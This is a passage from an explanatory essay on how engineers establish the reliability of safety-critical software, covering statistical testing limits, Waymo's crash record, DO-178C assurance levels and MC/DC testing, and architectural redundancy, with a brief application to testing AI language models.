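A single failure also gives a poor estimate of the failure rate, so a sound test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of these systems.

### Why fixing bugs doesn't shorten the wait enough

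In practice, testers fix the fault behind each failure they find and keep testing, so the program improves. Engineers have built "reliability growth models" that fit a curve to this improvement and extend it, in the hope of estimating the latest version's failure rate without testing that version from scratch.

Butler and Finelli analyzed data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix, 11% after the second, 0.26% after the third and 0.077% after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale the points lie fairly close to a straight line, with each fix removing about three quarters of the remaining failures on average.

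But a flight program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them in ten hours. To keep the chance of failure over the whole flight at 10⁻⁹, the chance per input has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the line stayed straight, the program would reach that rate after 23 fixes. But testers would have to find the 23rd fault before fixing it, and by then it would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At normal running speed, the expected wait is 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the expected wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

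These figures favor the method because they assume that a line fitted to six points stays straight while the failure rate falls by another eleven orders of magnitude, which nobody can check. Running several separately written programs and comparing their outputs doesn't solve the problem either, since the programs may share faults.

### Systems that rarely have to act

Testing takes much less time for a system that receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli kept the same target and assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second. A system with ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. With one input an hour it needs 32 years, with one a day about 16 months, and with one a month 16 days. They considered these figures optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody has to check the answers.

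Testing alone can often provide enough evidence for emergency equipment, because it rarely has to act. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) considers a nuclear power plant protection system that has to act twice a year for 30 years, or 60 times. If it fails once in 1,000 demands, the chance that it works all 60 times is 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94%. A few thousand tests without a failure can support that failure rate.

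The chance that a system will ever fail depends on how much it is used as well as on its failure rate. If 400 airliners make 3.6 million flights over 30 years, a flight-critical system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight has a 30% chance of failing at least once. If a million cars make three billion trips, even a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per trip has a 95% chance of failing at least once.

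Small programs can be tested very quickly. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated set-up at a British defence laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, using a control algorithm already in service. Supporting a claimed failure rate of at most one in a million with 99% confidence takes 4.61 million tests without a failure, which a 32-core machine could run at that speed in about eight minutes. For software that has to work continuously in real time, the claim is about failures per hour, so it takes 4.61 million hours of testing without a failure.

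### Which inputs, and who judges the answers?

AI models have a similar advantage. A developer can run thousands of copies of a language model in parallel and test more prompts in a day than the number of realistic test flights a flight computer could complete in decades, so the number of tests is no longer the obstacle. But the 3/*n* rule also depends on assumptions that a larger *n* doesn't make true.

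The tests must be drawn from the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that the system meets in real use. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users describe a medical emergency, but none of the developer's ten million test prompts do. If the chatbot passes every test but mishandles every emergency, the calculated limit on its failure rate is 0.00003%, while the real rate is at least 2%. Before release, the developer can only estimate what people will ask, and the estimate may be least accurate for unusual requests. The tests also have to be independent, and ten thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to ten thousand.

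Testers also need a reliable way to judge whether each answer is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. This can be the slowest part of testing. Ashmore's algorithm alone could process about a million cases a second on each core, but testing ran at only 320, mostly because each answer had to be checked against a formal specification. No formal specification exists for a good answer to a medical question, so developers who need millions of answers judged usually have to use another model. If that model misses half of all harmful answers at random, a test run that finds no harmful answers supports a limit of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, and developers can compensate by doubling the number of tests. But no number of tests will reveal a kind of harmful answer that the model always misses.

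Finally, past performance is evidence of future safety only if the system and its environment stay similar. Bloomfield and Rushby list some ordinary reasons why they might not: the system may accumulate stored information as it runs, its software may change, or its exposure to attackers may grow.

Any of these problems can be invisible in the test results. Ten million tests with no recorded failures look the same whether the prompts and the judge were good or bad, so evidence that they were good has to come from outside those results.

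### Starting with some confidence

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about one in two.

One way to get this result is to start by treating every possible failure rate λ as equally plausible. After *t* clean hours, high rates have become implausible, and the probability density of λ is *t*e^(−λ*t*). A system with rate λ survives a further *s* hours with probability e^(−λ*s*). Averaging that over the possible rates gives

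*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, this is a half. For a period ten times as long as the test, it is 1/11, or about 9%.

Engineers usually know more about a program than its test results. They may have inspected the code or proved that certain failures can't occur. This work can support confidence that the program has no relevant faults at all, which Bertolino and Strigini distinguish from confidence that it rarely fails. A program that rarely fails will still fail eventually if enough people use it for long enough. But if there is a 90% chance that a program has no dangerous faults, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail dangerously, however many aircraft carry it.

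Conservative Bayesian inference combines such confidence with test results. Bayesian inference revises the probability of a claim as evidence comes in. In the conservative version, engineers make only a few judgements, such as the probability that the system has no faults, and use the least favourable assumption about everything else. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, and it then runs for *n* hours without failing, it is likely to run for another 10*n* hours without failing.

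The tenfold gain comes almost entirely from the engineers' prior 95% confidence that the system has no faults. That leaves a 5% chance that it has faults and fails at an unknown rate. The worst case is a failure rate low enough for the system to pass the test but high enough to cause trouble afterwards. At the worst such rate, the chance of a failure in the next 10*n* hours is about 3.6%, compared with 91% without the prior confidence. But the engineers would have put that chance at no more than 5% before running any tests, so the test itself adds little assurance over this period. It is more useful over the next *n* hours alone, where it reduces the worst case from 5% to about 1.3%.

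The test is still worth running, because it can catch a system that is much worse than anyone expected. Bertolino and Strigini give two examples from spaceflight. The Space Shuttle's software originally had a fault that would upset its start-up more than once in 100 attempts. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it.

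Finding a sound basis for the 95% is harder. Bertolino and Strigini say engineers would ideally count how many similar programs from the same company had turned out to be free of faults, but in 1998 nobody was collecting those figures. They thought high confidence was plausible for a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a particular kind of failure that a proof rules out. Boeing, however, was confident about MCAS partly because of an assumed pilot reaction time that nobody had properly tested. Bloomfield and Rushby don't think anyone can currently understand components trained on data well enough to justify high confidence in them.

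### Releasing a system step by step

Even with the tenfold gain, a billion hours of service would need 100 million hours of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby reduce this further by building confidence in stages, which they call bootstrapping. In the first year of a new aircraft type, the few in service might fly 100,000 hours between them. To be confident about that year, testers need 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, which ten copies of the system could complete in six weeks. If the first year also passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours can support confidence in a larger number of hours, and so on.

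Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulating experience. The 50–50 result explains his objection, because without prior confidence, each clean period supports little more than an even chance of another of the same length. A company that keeps expanding its fleet on that basis is gambling every time. He accepts the method if it starts from justified confidence in the design, but points out that the first users still face a greater estimated risk than later ones.

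Bloomfield and Rushby concede this, but reply that it is ethically acceptable because even the first estimate of risk has to be low enough to count as safe, and later experience only lowers it. I think that is a fair answer as long as the initial confidence is justified. If it isn't, early users face a higher risk than estimated.

Bootstrapping also assumes that no failures happen. If one does happen, operators can investigate it and fix the cause. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which such fixes greatly improve safety in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. But this result holds only on average. The 737 MAX kept flying after its first crash, and the second came less than five months later.

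### What driverless cars have shown so far

Self-driving cars are a good test of these arguments, because researchers calculated the necessary mileage long before anyone had driven it. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated that cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide that evidence.

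The engineering.com article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers. This follows from the 3/*n* rule, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. According to Fortune (2016), the most experienced developer had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

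RAND assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock, which would need 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the fleet should be limited to 100. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the same distance takes 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but most of those cars would be on public roads before the test was complete.

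This is more or less what has happened, on a smaller scale. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published percentages work out at about 3 such crashes, against an expected 58. With so few crashes, Waymo may have been lucky, but even at the top of a 95% confidence interval, the true average would be about nine, or 85% below the human figure. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82%.

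*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by researchers at IIHS, the insurers' safety institute, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even trivial contact between a self-driving car and something else, while human drivers often don't report a dented bumper. To account for this, the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving Waymo's and other companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers.

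The result varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower overall, close to Waymo's own figure. IIHS made its own judgements but relied on Waymo for the mileage. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, so nobody can do the same calculation for most of Waymo's competitors.

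These records strongly support the claim that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. None of the cities included gets much snow, so results from places like Phoenix and Los Angeles are weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads that have been mapped in advance.

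Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths alone, and it counts them together with serious injuries. Its total is now very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would only just be distinguishable from luck.

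Matching human drivers may not be enough either. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even a tenfold reduction in deaths would be "nowhere near good enough" for driverless cars. They think it plausible that the target should be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. At 100 times better, the 3/*n* rule requires 27.5 billion miles without a death. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace it would take nearly 140 years to cover the distance. A bigger fleet would take less time, but it would expose more people to the cars before anyone knew whether they met the target.

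Waymo's growth is also an example of releasing a system step by step. According to figures cited by Teoh and colleagues, it drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. The 2020 driving could not have justified that expansion. Even if it included no serious crashes, 74,000 miles is only enough to show that the serious crash rate was below 40 per million miles, which is about 400 times the human rate in Phoenix. Koopman's condition therefore applied, and the justification for expanding at that stage had to come mainly from something other than the mileage.

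The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo explains that dividing the miles among them would weaken the statistics. That is true, but combining them means the 95% describes a series of systems rather than the one on the road today. This problem is shrinking as the fleet grows. Fifty million miles without a serious crash would support an upper limit of 0.06 serious crashes per million miles, well below the human figure of 0.21. Three months of driving could therefore now be enough to show that a single version has a lower serious crash rate than human drivers, but not to show the same for deaths.

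Even a very large total can hide a problem with one uncommon situation. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The company finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025 and recalled the software in December. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road-safety regulator began to examine on 6 November 2026 whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was in place (see also Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The reports suggest that the problem continued, but they don't prove that the cars became worse at stopping for school buses, because the fleet drove much more in that period.

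Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions with the buses or with children, so the incidents did not appear in crash statistics. Someone could find the problem only by starting from the requirement that a car must stop for a school bus and checking what the cars did when they encountered one.

Waymo says it uses its safety framework and safety case to decide, before each software release, whether its cars are safe enough, and that the crash data serve as a check afterwards. It does not treat the mileage as proof that the cars are safe enough.

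## What does aviation check before it trusts flight software?

Aircraft makers can't run flight software for a billion hours before they sell it, so most of their confidence must come from checks they make while designing and writing it. Three industry documents guide this work. ARP4761A gives methods for working out how an aircraft's functions could fail and how serious each failure would be. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C covers the software.

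None of the three is a law. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out that the American regulation behind them, section 25.1309, is less than a page long and doesn't mention software. In essence, it requires failures with very bad consequences to be very rare, and it forbids designs in which a single failure could have the worst consequences. The FAA accepts DO-178C as a way for software to comply, but a manufacturer may propose another.

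### From a hazard to an assurance level

Ground spoilers are panels on top of an airliner's wings that rise just after landing. They reduce the wings' lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels so the brakes can work effectively. On many airliners a computer raises them automatically.

Engineers first ask how a function could go wrong. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, notes that a function can fail by doing the wrong thing or by acting when it shouldn't, and that both are often worse than not working at all. If the spoilers stay down after landing, the aircraft needs more runway, but if they rise before landing, it can lose lift and crash. An Air Canada DC-8 crashed at Toronto in 1970, killing all 109 people on board, after the first officer raised the spoilers too early.

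ARP4761A's methods help engineers find such failures and classify each by severity. The severity determines the software's development assurance level, from A to E. Ansys, an engineering software company, names ARP4754B as the current guide to choosing the level. Each level has its own list of DO-178C objectives, some of which require independence, meaning that someone other than the author must check the work.

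| Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Level | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 8 |
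| Minor: slight inconvenience or extra work | may exceed 10⁻⁵ | D | 26 | 5 |
| No effect on safety | no limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. Other published counts show three fewer objectives with independence at each level from A to D. Either way, most of the extra objectives are added between levels D and C, and most of the extra independence requirements are added between C and A.

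Spoilers that rise in flight could be catastrophic, so software that could raise them would be level A. Engineers can also change the design, for example by making the computer wait for evidence that the aircraft is on the ground. But this safeguard could keep the spoilers down when the pilots need them, so the engineers have to repeat the analysis with the safeguard included.

Suppose they require the spoilers to rise if the pilots have armed them (A) and the main wheels on both sides are either carrying the aircraft's weight (B) or spinning faster than 72 knots (C). As a formula, this is "A and (B or C)". The requirement is a simplified version of the rule on the Airbus A320 in the early 1990s.

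### From the requirement to the code

Up to this point, the engineers have been asking what would be dangerous. The software team mostly checks only whether the program does what its requirements state. Rushby describes this as a deliberate division of labour, in which engineers analyse the systems for safety down to a certain level and check the parts below it only for correctness.

DO-178C lists what the team must achieve and which records it must produce, without prescribing how to write the software. The team plans the work, then turns the system requirement into high-level software requirements and those into low-level ones, which are detailed enough to program from. For the spoilers, a low-level requirement might be "set C to true when the wheel speed on both sides exceeds 72 knots". Reviewers check each stage against the one before for anything the team has left out or added.

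The team must also record how all these items connect. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes this tracing as running in both directions. A reviewer must be able to start from any system requirement and find its software requirements, code and tests, and to trace any piece of code back to a requirement. Code that can't be traced to a requirement counts against the developer even if it works.

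Some software decisions can't be traced to a system requirement. For example, the system requirement doesn't specify how long the wheels must spin before the computer accepts the sensor readings, so the software team has to choose. A tenth of a second may be harmless, but five seconds could use up a good part of the runway. DO-178C calls such a choice a derived requirement, and the team has to send it to the safety engineers, who consider whether it creates a new hazard.

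Testers write their tests from the requirements. Tests at wheel speeds of 10 and 150 knots would produce both possible values of C, but both would also pass if a programmer had typed 27 instead of 72. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) therefore recommends testing just below, exactly at and just above the threshold. Testers must also test outside the normal range. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (Mobility Engineering Technology) mentions illegal inputs and anomalous conditions. A wheel sensor might report a negative speed or stop reporting halfway through a landing.

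The tools used to develop and test the software also need checking. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, could introduce an error, and a program that analyses test results could miss one. A companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool, which means showing that developers can rely on it for a stated purpose. The evidence required depends on what could go wrong and which other checks the tool replaces. Qualifying a compiler takes so much work that most teams test the compiled program instead.

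Those tests are necessary because compilers sometimes add instructions that correspond to no line of source code. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement in a complicated modern program might run 75% or less of its machine-level statements. At level A, somebody has to verify the added instructions separately. Zietsman explains that if a qualified tool changes, the developer has to work out which of the old evidence still applies. If only the tool's environment changes, the developer has to show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one.

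### Four tests for one decision

Tests that cover every requirement may still leave parts of the code untested, so DO-178C requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself.

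Testing every combination of the three conditions in the spoiler rule would take eight tests, and each extra condition doubles the number. Hayhurst and colleagues found that in the software of five level A units, 81% of about 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 conditions there are about 69 billion combinations, which would take nearly 22 years to test at 100 tests a second. MC/DC can require as few as 37 tests for 36 conditions, one more than the number of conditions.

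For "A and (B or C)", it takes four:

| Test | A: armed | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | rise |
| 2 | false | true | false | stay down |
| 3 | true | false | false | stay down |
| 4 | true | false | true | rise |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A must have made the difference. Tests 1 and 3 isolate B in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate C. Three tests can't be enough, because B affects the outcome only when A is true and C is false, and C affects it only when A is true and B is false. Isolating both B and C therefore takes tests 1, 3 and 4. A is true in all three, so the testers need a fourth test with A false.

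Suppose a programmer forgot about the wheels and wrote a program that raises the spoilers whenever the pilots have armed them, even in the air. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy level B's rule, because the decision is true in one and false in the other. The faulty program would pass both but fail test 3. A program that ignored wheel speed would fail test 4, and one with "and" in place of "or" would fail test 1.

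The four tests would still pass if the programmer wrote "exactly one of B and C" by mistake, because B and C are never both true in any of them. In an ordinary landing the wheels carry weight and spin, so this mistake would keep the spoilers down almost every time. Any other set of four tests that meets the criterion would also miss it, because every such set leaves out the case in which all three conditions are true. Any sensible tester working from the requirements would include an ordinary landing, which is why Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage measures how thorough the tests are and is not a way of choosing them.

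Coverage analysis also helps find mistakes outside the tests. Suppose the written requirement mentions only arming and weight on the wheels, but a programmer added wheel speed (C) because it seemed sensible. Nobody testing from the requirement would think of test 4, so the analysis would show that no test had demonstrated the effect of C, and the team would have to find out why. If the aircraft needs C, the requirement is incomplete, and somebody has to add C to it, consider its safety and test it. If it doesn't, the team should remove the code, because it could raise the spoilers when nobody expects it.

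DO-178C doesn't let testers close the gap by reading the code and writing a test to fit it, although that would be quicker. Someone who works from the code tends to assume that whatever the program does is correct, and can't notice a requirement that the programmers forgot to implement. Rushby warns that anyone who proposes a cheaper substitute for MC/DC has to replace all of its benefits: thorough tests, detailed requirements and the absence of unreachable code.

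### From the computer to the aircraft

A program can meet all its requirements and still cause trouble once it shares an aircraft with other systems. Testers run it on the actual flight computer, then with the sensors and machinery it controls, and finally in flight. Rushby notes that developers get no credit under the software standard for the huge amount of testing on complete systems, though this testing probably contributes a good deal to safety.

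The FAA approves software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. Many dangerous situations come from interactions between systems that looked separate, often after something has broken, and nobody can find these interactions by examining a program alone. Early in a project, the manufacturer and the authority agree on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. Reviews follow at set points during development.

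FAA-approved engineers employed by the manufacturer carry out much of this oversight. Rushby acknowledges that this may look like "the fox guarding the henhouse". The argument for it is that insiders know the system better than visitors could, and that there are more of them. But it gives the FAA's own staff a less complete view, which mattered in the case of the 737 MAX.

### What has gone wrong in certified software

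Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, state that failed verification has not caused any accident involving a modern aircraft. The verification methods are mostly elementary, such as code reviews and testing, and they describe these methods as slow and expensive but well understood. They trace all the failures to requirements, including those for the 737 MAX, that were wrong for the real world.

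The spoiler rule was involved in one of the best-known cases. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and shifting wind. It touched down on one side first, and the main wheels on the other side took about nine seconds to reach the ground. During that time the computer didn't detect enough weight on both sides, and the wheels weren't spinning fast enough on the wet runway to satisfy the other condition. A was true while B and C were false, as in test 3. The computer kept the spoilers down, which is the correct result in the table, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Two people died. The landing speed and the weather also contributed, but testing against that requirement would not have revealed the danger, because the computer's response would have passed.

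In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, a paper on the previous edition of the standard, Daniels (2014) finds the same pattern in most of the incidents compiled by the safety researcher Peter Ladkin. The software did what its requirements specified, but in circumstances that nobody had foreseen.

An incident over the sea near Perth in August 2005 is harder to classify. A Boeing 777 suddenly pitched up because the unit that measures its motion had begun using data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The pilots disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. Australian investigators reported that the test requirements hadn't included this situation, so nobody had tested for it. In aviation's terms, that makes it a failure of requirements, although most people would call it a programming error.

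In October 2008, also off Western Australia, an Airbus A330 dived twice without any command from the pilots and injured more than 100 people. One of its three sensor units had sent brief false readings of the angle of attack. The flight computers could ignore a single false reading, but not two that came about 1.2 seconds apart, and the designers hadn't anticipated that pattern. *What Goes Wrong With Software Development And Why?* (Knight, 2011) includes this accident and the 777 incident in a list showing software's "mixed record". Rushby mentions another incident, in which false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched caused an aircraft taking off to retract the slats that give it extra lift at low speed.

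None of these events contradicts Bloomfield and Rushby, but their statement is partly true by definition. Verification covers only what the written requirements mention, so a mistake in handling any other situation counts as a requirements failure, even if a better programmer or a more curious tester would have caught it. Daniels's claim that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because of a software failure depends on the same definition. The Warsaw aircraft was destroyed, but its software obeyed a bad requirement, so the loss doesn't count as a software failure.

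The statement is still informative. Flight programs have a great many written requirements, and by 2014 more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. If programmers often broke those requirements and testers often missed the errors, some of the resulting accidents would probably have become known. But the distinction makes no difference to passengers. A developer in another industry who copied only DO-178C would be copying the part of the process that addresses the smaller problem.

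The record also covers only onboard software. Investigators partly blamed the 1997 crash of Korean Air flight 801 in Guam on a wrongly configured database on the ground, and Rushby notes that ground systems have traditionally followed different criteria.

### How much credit does the process deserve?

Developers have long complained about the effort. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports on an industry survey in which many respondents called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. Much of a team's output is documentation, including plans, review records, trace tables and test reports. A long list of objectives also tempts teams to collect evidence without asking what it proves. In the 2015 talk *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, NASA researcher Holloway warned of "grave dangers" in emphasising evidence over argument.

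The standard itself is open to this criticism, because it gives no explicit argument that its objectives make software safe. Rushby assumes that the committee members had one in mind when they chose the objectives, and Holloway (2015) set out to reconstruct it in *Explicate ’78*. Without a stated argument, a developer who wants to use a different method has to show that it serves an objective's purpose when nobody has stated what that purpose is.

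Daniels disagrees with those who want a shorter list of objectives. If nobody knows which objectives keep aircraft safe, someone trying to save money could remove one that does. This is a good reason for caution in aviation, where the full set of objectives has a long record, but a weaker reason for another industry to adopt the set, since nobody can tell which objectives would work there.

A more fundamental problem is that nobody has published measurements connecting the assurance levels to the failure rates they correspond to on paper. A catastrophic failure has to be 100 times rarer than a hazardous one. Yet under DO-178B, level A had 66 objectives and level B had 65, though level A also required some additional independence. It isn't obvious why those differences would make software fail 100 times less often.

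The little evidence available doesn't show such a difference. Daniels cites the best-known comparison of levels A and B, in which Andy German applied static analysis (examining code without running it) to software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. German found no significant difference between the two levels in the rate of anomalies. An anomaly may never cause a failure, so this doesn't prove that level A software is no safer, but it doesn't support a hundredfold gap either.

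To connect checks of correctness with failure rates, Rushby builds on Bertolino and Strigini's idea that a program may have no dangerous faults at all. He calls such a program "perfect". For one occasion on which a program has to act,

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

More checking can lower the first factor on the right by raising confidence that the program is perfect, and testing can lower the second. Regulators of nuclear protection systems assume that the software is imperfect, so they set the first factor to 1 and rely on extensive testing. Aircraft certification in effect sets the second factor to 1, so the process alone would have to bring the first down to about one in a billion.

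Rushby doubts that it does. From the incidents, he estimates that recent flight software may fail about once in 10⁷ hours, or more often. If testing of complete systems accounts for a factor of 10⁻³, the process would have to supply only 10⁻⁴, or one imperfect program in 10,000. He presents this as a rough sketch that doesn't carefully distinguish failures per use from failures per hour. Even one in 10,000 may be too optimistic, because several certified programs have turned out to have dangerous flaws, and at that rate one would expect several only among tens of thousands of different programs.

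Other things may explain part of aviation's good record. Rushby lists companies with long experience, designs that change slowly and careful investigation of every accident. He worried in 2011 that manufacturers were outsourcing more software work to firms without that tradition and supervising them less closely. Daniels adds pilots, who have sometimes rescued an aircraft from its automation, as they did near Perth. He also proposes an experiment in which teams would verify existing open-source software to levels D, C, B and A, and compare the number of defects found with the effort spent. He doubts that the industry would release its historical data, or even that such data exist.

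DO-178C was always meant to check that software conforms to its requirements, while ARP4754B and ARP4761A deal with whether those requirements are right. But the incidents suggest that problems arise when systems engineers hand the work over to the software team. Rushby wants safety analysis to continue into the high-level software requirements, with automated tools that search the huge number of cases for dangerous ones. He also suggests a simple program that monitors the aircraft-level safety requirements during flight and raises an alarm if a system breaks them, so that other systems ignore that system's commands. Such a monitor could stop a faulty computer from raising the spoilers in the air, but it wouldn't have raised them at Warsaw.

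## How can a system's architecture reduce what has to be trusted?

The checks that aviation requires for level A software are slow and expensive, so engineers try to design systems in which very little software needs them. A lift works this way. Its motor controller can be complicated and not very reliable, and the car still won't fall, because a mechanical brake grips the guide rails if the car moves too fast. To be confident of this, an inspector has to examine the brake and the rails but needs to know almost nothing about the controller.

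A system's architecture consists of its parts and the barriers and connections between them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual aim as separating the parts that prevent harm from the parts that do the ordinary work, and keeping the harm-preventing parts small and simple. The whole can then be safer than its least reliable part, provided the barriers work and the parts don't all fail for the same reason.

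### Keeping programs apart on one computer

The simplest way to separate computer systems is to house each one in its own box. On the Airbus A320 of the 1980s, each computer had its own processor, memory and power supply, and was meant to shut down harmlessly after a serious failure. But the boxes and the wiring between them were heavy, which added to fuel use. To reduce this weight, Boeing moved many of the 777's functions into a shared central computer, according to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995).

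Partitioning stops a faulty program on a shared computer from overwriting another program's memory or using up all the processor's time. The operating system gives each program its own area of memory, and the hardware blocks any attempt to write outside it. The programs also run on a fixed schedule. If a maintenance logging program allotted 5 milliseconds in every 50 gets stuck in an endless loop, it wastes only its own 5 milliseconds, and the next program starts on time.

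Unless a computer is partitioned, any program on it could disrupt a level A program, so developers would have to check all of them to level A. Partitioning lets a level D program share the processor while only the level A program and the partitioning itself need the most thorough checks. Bloomfield and Rushby rank the mechanisms that enforce an architecture, such as partitioning, among the most difficult engineering problems in computer science, and advise developers to use well-proven products, not "homespun" ones.

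Partitions also don't check the data that programs are allowed to send each other. Bartley's *Boeing B-777* (2001) describes a gateway that passes data from the plane's general networks to its separate flight-control network. Such a barrier can limit which systems send which data, but a wrong value in the right format can still get through. Partitioning would not have stopped MCAS from acting on the false reading from its single sensor, because the reading arrived through a connection that MCAS was supposed to use.

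### Three channels and a vote

Engineers can also protect a system against a failing part by installing several of them. Suppose three computers do the same calculation, each fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and a voter passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. The system fails only if two or more computers fail in the same hour. If *p* is the chance that one computer fails in an hour, and the computers fail independently, the chance of that is

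3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

With *p* = 10⁻⁴, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 3 in 100 million, so the system is more than 3,000 times less likely to fail than any one of its computers.

Now suppose that 1% of each computer's failures have a cause that strikes all three at once, such as a lightning strike or a fault in a program they share. These common-cause failures happen once in a million hours, and voting is useless against them. They raise the system's failure rate more than thirtyfold:

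| Share of failures that hit all three computers | System failures per hour |
|---|---|
| none | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Using more reliable computers reduces common-cause failures less than it reduces independent double failures. If each computer becomes ten times as reliable, independent double failures become 100 times rarer, but common-cause failures become only ten times rarer if they still make up 1% of all computer failures.

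Engineers can reduce shared causes of physical failure with separate housings, separate power supplies and electrical isolation. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider it reasonable to assume that components then fail independently. They don't accept this assumption for software. Three copies of a program contain the same faults and give the same wrong answer to the same input, so a voter that compares their outputs detects no disagreement.

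Testing is a poor way to find out how many failures the computers share. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

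### Do separately written programs fail separately?

To avoid faults that copies of a program might share, different teams could each write their own version from the same specification, a method called N-version programming. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million inputs.

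The programs were fairly reliable, failing on average on 0.07% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs, but Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs. They rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli cite later experiments by other researchers that confirmed the result.

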